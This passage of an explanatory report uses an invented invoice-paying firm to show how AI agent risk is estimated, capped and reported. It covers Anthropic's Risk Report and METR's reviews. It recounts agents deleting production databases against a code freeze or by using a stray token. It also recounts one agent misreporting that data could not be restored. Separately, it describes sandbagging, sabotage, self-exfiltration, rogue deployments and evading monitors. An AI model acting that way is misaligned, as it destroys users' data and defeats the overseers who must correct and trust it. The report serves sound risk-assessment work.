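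Barrett and colleagues think NIST's description of moderate harm as "serious" and "significant" places it too close to high on the scale. They kept the wording for consistency but recommended that NIST consider changing it.

A single rating also poorly describes an event whose cost varies widely. Most wrong payments might cost Marlow a few thousand dollars, while one in a thousand costs millions. Marlow could rate the typical case "low" and the rare one "high", but it needs the whole distribution of costs to estimate the annual total.

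### Why the average loss is so uncertain

Suppose Marlow's losses from wrong payments follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013), a paper on banks' losses from operational failures, notes that this distribution often fits such data well. The distribution has a heavy tail, so rare, very large losses can make up much of the total.

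Let the median loss be $2,000, so half of all wrong payments cost less than that. The spread depends on the standard deviation of the logarithms, *σ*. If *σ* is 2, about two-thirds of losses are between $270 and $14,800. If it is 2.5, they are between $160 and $24,400. The average loss is:

average = median × e^(*σ*²/2)

This gives about $14,800 when *σ* is 2 and $45,500 when it is 2.5. The annual loss would then be about $3.0 million or $9.1 million at 200 wrong payments a year, the upper bound from Marlow's 3,000 clean tests.

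Marlow would struggle to tell from experience which figure was right. If it estimated *σ* at 2.25 from records of 30 losses, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.0. The average loss could then be anywhere from about $10,000 to $190,000, even if Marlow knew the median exactly. The records would also tend to leave out the largest losses. When *σ* is 2.5, the largest 1% of losses account for 57% of the expected total, but there is a 74% chance that a sample of 30 losses includes none of them.

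The true distribution may have an even heavier tail. Under a power law, the probability of a loss greater than *x* is:

P(loss > *x*) = (*θ*/*x*)^*α*

Here *θ* is the smallest possible loss, and *α*, the tail index, determines how quickly large losses become rare. If *α* is 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about twice as much to the expected loss as the one before it, and the total grows without limit. The distribution has an infinite mean when *α* is 1 or less.

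Such distributions are common in data on losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews studies that found tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. For banks' operational losses, the index ranged from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business and was below 1 in six. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly fitted distributions with infinite means, regardless of business sector.

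Marlow can't lose an infinite amount, so it could get a finite average by cutting the distribution off at the most it could lose. Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. Marlow would have to guess the cutoff, because it has never seen a loss that large, and the average depends on that guess. With a median loss of $2,000 and an *α* of 0.7, the average is about $33,000 if the largest possible loss is $5 million, and about $68,000 if it is $50 million.

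### Limiting each loss

Marlow can instead choose the largest possible loss itself. Suppose its bank releases only the first $10,000 of any invoice and holds the rest until the supplier confirms that the money has arrived. A payment to the wrong account then can't cost more than $10,000 in lost money:

| Assumed distribution, median $2,000 | Average loss, no limit | Per year | Average loss, $10,000 limit | Per year |
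|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, *σ* = 2 | $14,800 | $3.0 million | $3,800 | $0.76 million |
| Lognormal, *σ* = 2.5 | $45,500 | $9.1 million | $4,000 | $0.81 million |
| Power law, *α* = 0.7 | Infinite | Infinite | $3,700 | $0.73 million |

The limit brings all three estimates within about $75,000 of each other, so Marlow hardly needs to know which distribution is right. Without it, the two lognormal estimates differ by $6.1 million and the third is useless. Marlow can also set a maximum for the total loss without knowing the median, since 200 losses of $10,000 come to $2 million.

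Marlow can therefore limit the largest losses instead of estimating them. It still has to estimate how often wrong payments happen, because 400 would cost twice as much as 200. But it can learn that from tests and replays, whereas learning about the largest losses could take decades.

The limit also costs money. If a fifth of Marlow's 50,000 invoices exceed $10,000 and each confirmation costs $3, Marlow will spend $30,000 a year on confirmations. That is well worth it if there are 200 wrong payments a year. If there are only two, the limit saves an average of $22,000 a year when *σ* is 2, which is less than the confirmations cost, and $83,000 when *σ* is 2.5, which is more. Whether the limit pays for itself would then depend again on the unknown tail, though Marlow might still want it as protection against a ruinous loss.

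### Losses outside the limit

A limit on each invoice doesn't limit the total. A fraudster who has changed a large supplier's bank details could still collect $5 million through 500 invoices of $10,000 each. The agent could also get around the limit without bad intent, by splitting a $50,000 invoice into five payments because the bank had held back part of the first one. Marlow needs a second limit on the total it sends to any account with new bank details. This limit should last until the supplier confirms receipt by phone, because 30 days would be too short if only 40% of suppliers complained of a missing payment within a month.

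For a limit that renews each day, the largest loss is:

largest loss = daily limit × days until someone stops the payments

With a limit of $10,000 a day per account, a fraud that lasted 60 days could cost $600,000.

Payment limits don't prevent losses from data leaks. One email containing a price agreement could cost a supplier a $2 million contract without moving any money. Marlow could let the agent open only one supplier's records during each task, which would reduce the number of agreements it could leak at once but wouldn't limit the loss from any single agreement. Cyber losses have some of the heaviest tails in the research, so capping payments could still leave Marlow's most uncertain losses uncapped.

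Harm can also spread outside the company. A missing $10,000 costs Marlow at most $10,000 plus repairs, but a supplier could lose far more if it then defaulted on a loan. The limit could also harm honest suppliers, who would have to wait for the rest of every large invoice. IMDA describes how errors can grow as later steps build on them. For instance, if an agent invents an inventory figure, other systems may order far too much stock. Marlow can limit its agent's actions but has little control over how other companies' systems use the results.

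### When a limit fails

A written instruction is a weak limit on the harm an agent can do. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and his company, SaaStr, says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

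The lasting damage was small. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the app was a demonstration, although the data were real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Without a backup, the same command could have done far more damage. An estimate of the loss based on the agent's own account would have been much too high.

The command reached live data because Replit used one database for both development and production (the version real users depend on). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the two automatically, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a version of this separation in which changes went to the development database first and developers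 had to move them into production themselves.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. The agent's changes can reach the production database only when a user publishes an app. Replit then applies any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, to the production database as well. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protecting the data then depends on the user reading the warning.

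Marlow could use the same design for supplier records. The agent would edit a copy, and its changes would take effect only after the clerk approved them. This would also stop the agent from paying into a new account before the clerk's afternoon review.

Separating an agent's test environment from production can also fail to prevent harm. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it found an access token that also worked on production data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS hadn't realised the token allowed this, but cautions that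 some details came from the chatbot itself.

An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and the backups stored with it in a single command, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The data were eventually recovered, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also records harm to the company's customers. PocketOS had a separate environment and backups as safeguards, but the same token let the agent get past both.

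Marlow's estimate now depends on how reliably the $10,000 limit works, so its calculation can include the chance that the limit fails. If 2% of wrong payments get around the limit, the lognormal estimates rise only slightly, to $0.81 million and $0.97 million a year. If 10% do, the estimates rise to $0.98 million and $1.64 million, and the choice of distribution matters again. With the power law, even a tiny chance of failure makes the average loss infinite.

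That question is easier to test. Marlow's staff can attempt 300 payments that the bank ought to hold. If the bank holds all 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for payments of that kind. The bound doesn't cover routes that nobody tries, such as a forgotten password for a second bank account, so staff should also search for every credential the agent could reach.

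### Singapore's guidance on setting limits

Singapore's government has published some of the most detailed official advice on limiting in advance what an agent can do. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced this governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA released an expanded version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

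IMDA recommends three kinds of limit. Organisations should give an agent only the access it needs. Where a set procedure exists, they should have the agent follow it rather than plan every step. They should also restrict the area the agent can affect, for example by running it in an isolated environment, and have a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits that work the same way every time, such as access controls, over instructions to the model, which the agent may bypass or "forget". The Replit case supports this preference. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

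The framework also calls for human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments. Applied literally, this would require Marlow's staff to approve 50,000 payments a year, and IMDA warns that constant approvals lead to fatigue and excessive trust in the system. Another arrangement the framework describes, in which people approve only payments above a set amount, would suit Marlow better. To check that reviewers are still attentive, the framework suggests tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

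A case study in the framework shows how a company can set tighter limits on an agent where it could do more harm. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Marlow could similarly let its agent pay small invoices to established accounts, require approval for new bank details, and forbid it from deleting supplier records.

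IMDA says that some risk will always remain and that each organisation should decide whether it is tolerable. It doesn't provide a formula for calculating that risk, so a company that followed all of this advice would still have to produce its own estimate.

### When many losses have one cause

The annual totals for Marlow assume that each wrong payment is a separate accident. If so, large and small losses partly cancel out over a year. Copies of one model can make the same mistake, however, and then the losses don't average out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula for the variance of an average across *N* agents:

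variance of the average = (1 − *ρ*)*v*/*N* + *ρv*

Here *v* is the variance for one agent and *ρ* is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies to Marlow's losses. With the $10,000 limit and a *σ* of 2, individual losses have a standard deviation of about $3,800. If 200 losses are independent, their total has a standard deviation of about $54,000. If the correlation between losses is only 0.1, the total's standard deviation rises to about $250,000. The expected total is $760,000 in both cases, but Marlow needs a larger reserve for a bad year when losses are correlated.

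Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the remainder across models. Averaging the decisions of any number of such models would remove only about half of the variance in this remainder. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they were.

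In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the agents' similar behaviour helped when they had accurate information, because together they moved prices towards the true value. When every agent read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline in markets made up entirely of AI agents. The simulation had only one asset, and the researchers leave open whether the same happens in other fields.

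Evidence from other tasks also suggests that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

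Correlation weakens safeguards as well as averages. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones, and the errors of two such agents had a correlation of 0.68. Suppose Marlow uses a second copy of its model to check the first, and each copy misses one forgery in 50. Both would miss one in 2,500 if their errors were independent, but about one in 73 if the correlation were 0.68. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agreement between such agents can make a shared error look reliable. A different company's model might do better, but Kim and colleagues' results give Marlow reason to measure the overlap instead of assuming there is none. The clerk's phone call to the supplier is a more independent check because it uses information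 that neither model has.

A limit on each loss doesn't prevent a single fault from causing many losses. Marlow pays about 200 invoices each working day. If a new version of the model sent all of them to the wrong accounts, the company could lose $2 million in a day, even with every payment within the $10,000 limit. Marlow can reduce this risk by giving the new version only 5% of invoices at first, or about ten a day, which would limit the loss to $100,000 a day. It should keep the share that low until suppliers confirm receiving the first payments.

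## Stating the result as a number, a rating or an argument

Marlow's analyst can now estimate that the agent will send about 20 payments a year to wrong accounts, at an average cost of $3,800 each if the $10,000 limit holds. The analyst needs to state this result so that managers can act on it and an insurer or supplier can check it. Organisations usually state a risk as a number, a rating such as "low", or a written argument that the system is safe enough.

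### A number and its conditions

"The risk of a wrong payment is 0.01%" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The figure could refer to tasks or to payments, and it could describe the current model or any later one. A full statement from Marlow would have six parts:

| Part | Marlow's statement |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent, without any fraud, pays an invoice into an account that does not belong to the supplier |
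| Period and exposure | 1 January to 31 December 2027, 200,000 tasks |
| Range | 4 to 100 wrong payments, with a best estimate of 20; at $3,800 each, a cost to Marlow of about $15,000 to $380,000 |
| Confidence | 80% that the number of wrong payments falls in this range |
| Evidence | 20 wrong payments in a replay of 200,000 past tasks; most earlier forecasts of this kind came within a factor of five |
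| Conditions | The same model, instructions and permissions, with the $10,000 limit in force |

Marlow's range is wider than the 12 to 31 that chance alone would give, because it also allows for errors in the replay. The 80% is a judgement, but Marlow can check it over time. If it makes 50 such statements and the true figure falls within only 25 of the ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

For rare events, Marlow should give a range for the yearly rate rather than the count. The number of $5 million frauds next year will almost certainly be zero or one, so a range of "0 to 1" would be useless to the managers. The figures from Marlow's experts imply between 0.00125 and 0.32 frauds a year, with a middle value of 0.02 (one every 50 years) and an average of 0.061 (one every 16 years). If managers saw only the middle value or only the average, their plans would depend on which one they were given.

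### Ratings and risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and magnitude on the other. Each cell has a rating. In the simplest version, Marlow could draw one line at a 10% chance per year and another at a loss of $1 million. A scenario above both lines is "high", a scenario above one is "medium", and the rest are "low". Two invented scenarios show what can go wrong:

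| Likelihood in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | $1.1 million | High | $121,000 |
| 9% | $10 million | Medium | $900,000 |

The scenario rated "high" has an expected loss about a seventh as large as the one rated "medium". If Marlow spent its safety budget on "high" risks first, it would start with the smaller problem. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that matrices do worst when more likely harms tend to be smaller, and that they can then be less useful than choosing at random. Marlow's scenarios follow this pattern, since its frauds are rarer than its duplicate payments but cost more.

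Cox also showed that no choice of ratings can remove the problem entirely. Suppose Marlow requires every "high" risk to have a larger expected loss than every "low" one. The lowest likelihood band extends down to zero, so each of its cells includes risks with almost no expected loss. Therefore, none of those cells can be rated "high", even the one for the largest disasters.

Ratings also depend on how the analyst divides risks into entries. A 12% chance of losing $2 million is rated "high". If the analyst separately lists two routes to that loss, each with a 6% chance, Marlow has two "medium" risks instead of one "high" risk, although nothing about the agent has changed.

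Matrices can still be a good choice. A team can rate 40 scenarios in an afternoon, and must discuss both likelihood and magnitude to do so. When the evidence supports only a rough estimate, a more precise figure adds little. Managers may also have reasons not to rank risks by expected loss alone, such as avoiding any loss that would bankrupt the company.

A better design also limits the errors. Suppose each band on both axes of the grid covers a factor of ten, and the analyst adds the two band numbers to get the rating. The two scenarios in the table then receive the same rating. A scenario can still have up to ten times the expected loss of one rated one level higher, but scenarios two or more levels apart are always in the right order. That is accurate enough to choose which scenarios to study first.

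### Safety cases

A rating gives no reasons, so a reader who doubts it has nothing specific to dispute. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author divides that claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing until test results, records or calculations can support each one.

Marlow's main claim might be that wrong payments will cost it no more than $1 million in lost money in 2027. Three smaller claims would be enough to establish this:

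- The agent will make no more than 100 wrong payments.
- The bank will never release more than $10,000 of an invoice before the supplier confirms receipt.
- The agent has no other way to send money.

Writing the claims down exposes a gap in the evidence. Even if the bank held all 300 of Marlow's test payments, that would only support claiming a failure rate of up to 1%, not "never". Marlow must either weaken the claim or find better evidence, such as a technical guarantee from the bank.

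A case with many claims can also be much less certain than any one of them. If Marlow is 95% sure of each of the three claims, the chance that at least one is false is between 5% and 15%, depending on how strongly the claims tend to be false together.

Authors who set out to defend a conclusion may overlook evidence against it. Contractors had prepared a safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

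OpenAI introduced safety cases for its frontier models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Each step would need its own argument, because staff may give a model access to company code, while release lets people outside the company use it.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers events up to 15 July, combines ratings with an argument. One section assesses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to cause great harm. It mainly considers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable internal model.

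Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm:

1. holding back effort across safety research, known as sandbagging;
2. sabotaging particular pieces of safety research;
3. hiding weaknesses in code that would help later misaligned models;
4. corrupting the training data of later models;
5. copying itself out of the company and operating independently;
6. running inside the company without permission for a long time;
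7. undermining research at other major AI developers;
8. undermining decisions in major governments.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the definitions behind the ratings. Misalignment is a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model, and if it could plausibly influence the output. It does not have to be visible. Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

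Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. It is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The ratings apply to the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards:

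risk = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

Here *p* is the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic supplies verbal ratings instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability, *p* | Harm if it exists, *h* | Share not prevented, *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
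| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | (see previous column) | Low |

thezvi objects that this formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its terms. It does help critics locate their disagreements, however. He accepts that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but disputes the "somewhat low" beside it. If Anthropic had failed to notice misalignment across a broad range of inputs, he argues, it probably would not have prevented the harm either. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

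Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without writing out the steps, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. Anthropic can then treat the lack of observed plotting as evidence that there is none.

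An invented example shows how much this claim matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and an aligned model never shows signs of misalignment. If a misaligned model can't hide the signs, an investigation would find them 95% of the time, so finding none lowers the chance of severe misalignment to about 0.6%. If it can hide them, an investigation would find them only 5% of the time, so finding none lowers the chance only to 9.5%. If there is a 10% chance that the model can hide them, finding none lowers the chance of severe misalignment to 1.5%, almost three times the figure for a model that certainly can't. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

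Anthropic's case for safeguards uses a similar chain of claims: a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, many of these would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and staff would then act. If a model made 20 independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of being visible to monitors, and the monitors had a 20% chance of catching each visible attempt, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one. But if the model acted only where nobody was monitoring, or used a method that the monitors always missed, 20 attempts would be no easier to catch than one. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models committed break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic noticed only when it searched old transcripts.

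Anthropic adds two more terms, one for harm outside the eight pathways and one for misalignment that someone deliberately engineered, and rates both as low. The term for other pathways is like Marlow's *R*, the loss from scenarios nobody has listed, and Anthropic relies mainly on how carefully it searched for pathways. thezvi considers this insufficient. Showing that eight anticipated threats are under control is weak evidence about a threat nobody anticipated, because Anthropic designed its defences with those eight in mind.

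### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's claims would support a rating of "very low" for the eight pathways, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased, partly after that summer's incidents. This is reasonable if risk means expected harm, since a 10% doubt about one claim almost tripled the answer in the example above. thezvi adds that the total could not have been "very low" anyway, because Anthropic rated deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

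Because Anthropic rated the risk from its models in words rather than numbers, a reader can tell that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic then rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in its report on Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August 2026 the rating was "low".

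The definition of the harm also changed. The Opus 4.6 report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the August definition excludes honest mistakes. Most of Marlow's wrong payments would therefore not count as misalignment, and the "low" rating is not an estimate of how often they would happen.

A rating can also be wrong because the assessment behind it left something out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic retrospectively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". The February assessment did not cover the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on the models. Anthropic thought this gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but said that finding it was a reason to think other unknown gaps were more likely.

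### What METR concluded

In October 2026, the outside evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than the strength of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

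In its May review, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different part of the February report. It agreed with the report that the risk from models automating research and development was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

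A reviewer can thus support a rating without supporting the argument for it, but the argument affects whether the rating still holds for the next model. If the risk was low because of better safeguards, they might still work after an upgrade, but if it was low because the model had limited capability, each upgrade weakens the conclusion and someone has to assess the risk again.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, uses a different structure. It assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examines the agents' means (what harmful actions they can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed despite safeguards).

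All three conditions have to hold, so the chance of a rogue deployment cannot exceed the chance of the least likely condition. If there were a 5% chance that agents had the means, the chance of a rogue deployment would be at most 5%, whatever their motives. This limit holds even if the conditions are not independent, whereas simply multiplying their three probabilities assumes that they are. It also shows which condition the conclusion depends on.

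METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

This structure depends less on data than Anthropic's formula does, but "plausibly" is no more precise than "low". METR also examined only one kind of event, while Anthropic rated eight pathways, so the two results can't be compared directly. METR's assessment is broader in another way, because it covers four companies and how they use and monitor their agents, rather than a single model.

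### Access, redactions and independence

How much a review adds depends partly on what the reviewers saw and whether the company could stop them from publishing. METR's terms varied considerably during 2026. In November it published a further review of the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much better access than it had for the October one:

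| Assessment | What METR saw | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information on use and monitoring | No right to approve the report, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
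| Automated R&D review, November | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

Redactions can make a risk look smaller to the public than it is. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

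Companies could also withdraw silently from METR's May assessment, so readers would not have known if one had joined, seen that it was going badly and left. METR disclosed that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with companies affected some decisions. It stood by its conclusions, but said the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability.

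Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it grants. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

METR's published criticism is some evidence against this view. METR called Anthropic's case "far from adequate" in a review that Anthropic could have vetoed. But published criticism can't show which criticisms a reviewer chose not to make, and it doesn't give METR any power to stop a deployment.

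On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. The journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. This answers part of Gyges's September criticism, but Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues.

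Better access is of limited use if the claims are too vague to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that most companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague in this way. Cotra, who works at METR, wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge how well the evaluator did. Marlow could apply this by giving its insurer the test results and the list of failed cases along with the rating, after removing suppliers' names.

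### Comparing the result with a threshold

A threshold is the level of risk at which an organisation has committed to act, for example by adding a safeguard or stopping a deployment. Suppose Marlow's managers will accept a $5 million fraud no more than once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The experts' middle value of 0.02 is below this threshold, but their average of 0.061 is above it. Three of the nine combinations of expert estimates exceed the threshold, so if all nine are equally likely, there is a one-in-three chance that the agent's true rate is above it.

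Marlow should therefore decide in advance which figure it will compare with the threshold. If it waits for the results, managers who want to keep the agent can choose the middle value, and those who want to remove it can choose the average. For harm it could not survive, Marlow could require at least a 95% chance that the rate is below the threshold. The agent would fail that test on present evidence.

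Thresholds stated in words leave more room for argument. In its November review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. Marlow could similarly set a warning at 0.03 frauds a year, which would give it time to act before reaching 0.05.

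Organisations can also move the threshold. Anthropic revised its definitions for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons before the August report. thezvi considers the new wording on research acceptable, but worries that the definition for biological weapons has become too narrow. He expects AI developers to change or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. New evidence might justify such a change, but he wants companies to make real sacrifices before changing a threshold, especially when a decision is pending. Marlow could require that any new threshold apply only to later decisions.

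When a range straddles the threshold, more testing can help if it addresses the largest source of doubt. Marlow's experts were unsure about both the agent and the clerk. If tests showed that the agent accepts at most 2% of forgeries and the clerk misses at most 5% of those, the top of the range would fall to 0.02 frauds a year, well below the threshold. Testing only one of them would not be enough, because the top of the range would still be 0.08.

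Marlow can change the deployment instead of narrowing the estimate. If phoning suppliers before every first payment to a new account prevented 90% of frauds, the highest of the nine rates would fall from 0.32 to 0.032 a year. All nine would then be below 0.05, although the experts would be no closer to agreeing on the true rate. Until the calls begin, Marlow can withdraw the agent's permission to change bank details and have a clerk make those changes.

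## What documenting known limitations can and cannot replace

For some harms, Marlow will not be able to estimate even a wide range. Suppose its managers want the agent to settle disputes with suppliers by email. Marlow has no records of an agent doing this and cannot find comparable cases. Its experts' estimates of how often the agent would wrongly accuse a supplier of fraud run from never to once a week. The analyst can still list what the agent does badly. NIST, the EU and AI developers all treat such lists as part of managing risk, so Marlow needs to know how much of an estimate a list can replace.

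### Cards, instructions and knowledge limits

Developers often publish limitations in a model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a model card covers what a model does, how it performs for different groups of people, and its known limitations. A system card adds the risks of the deployed system as a whole. OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are system cards.

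Neither kind of card covers Marlow's mailbox, bank connection or clerk. Practitioners who contributed to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted an "agent card" that would also list an agent's tools and level of autonomy, and give evidence that the agent has only the access it needs.

The same name also refers to a file that an agent publishes so that others can find it and send it work. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) examines these files, which the publisher can sign cryptographically. The signature proves who issued the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true or safe. If a supplier's agent had a signed card stating that it never changes bank details by email, Marlow would know who made that claim but not whether it was true.

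The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may reduce that accuracy;
- known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
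- the measures that let people oversee the system.

Providers must therefore state how accurate the system is, but they only have to describe the circumstances that create a risk, not how likely harm is. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If deployers have reason to think that even correct use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules and would probably not apply to Marlow's agent, but Marlow could ask its supplier for the same information.

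NIST's voluntary framework has a similar provision for a wider group. Under MAP 2.2, organisations document "the AI system's knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help people make decisions. For example, Marlow's agent cannot distinguish a supplier's email from one sent by a fraudster who has taken over the supplier's mailbox, and a clerk who knows this has a reason to phone the supplier.

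### What agent developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of what developers publish about their agents. They chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 kinds of information about each. The sample has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. All were publicly available by 31 December 2025, and each was popular or came from a prominent developer. All were also general-purpose, so an agent sold only for paying invoices would not have qualified.

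| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Reports results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| Has no information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Has no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that it is an AI | 21 |

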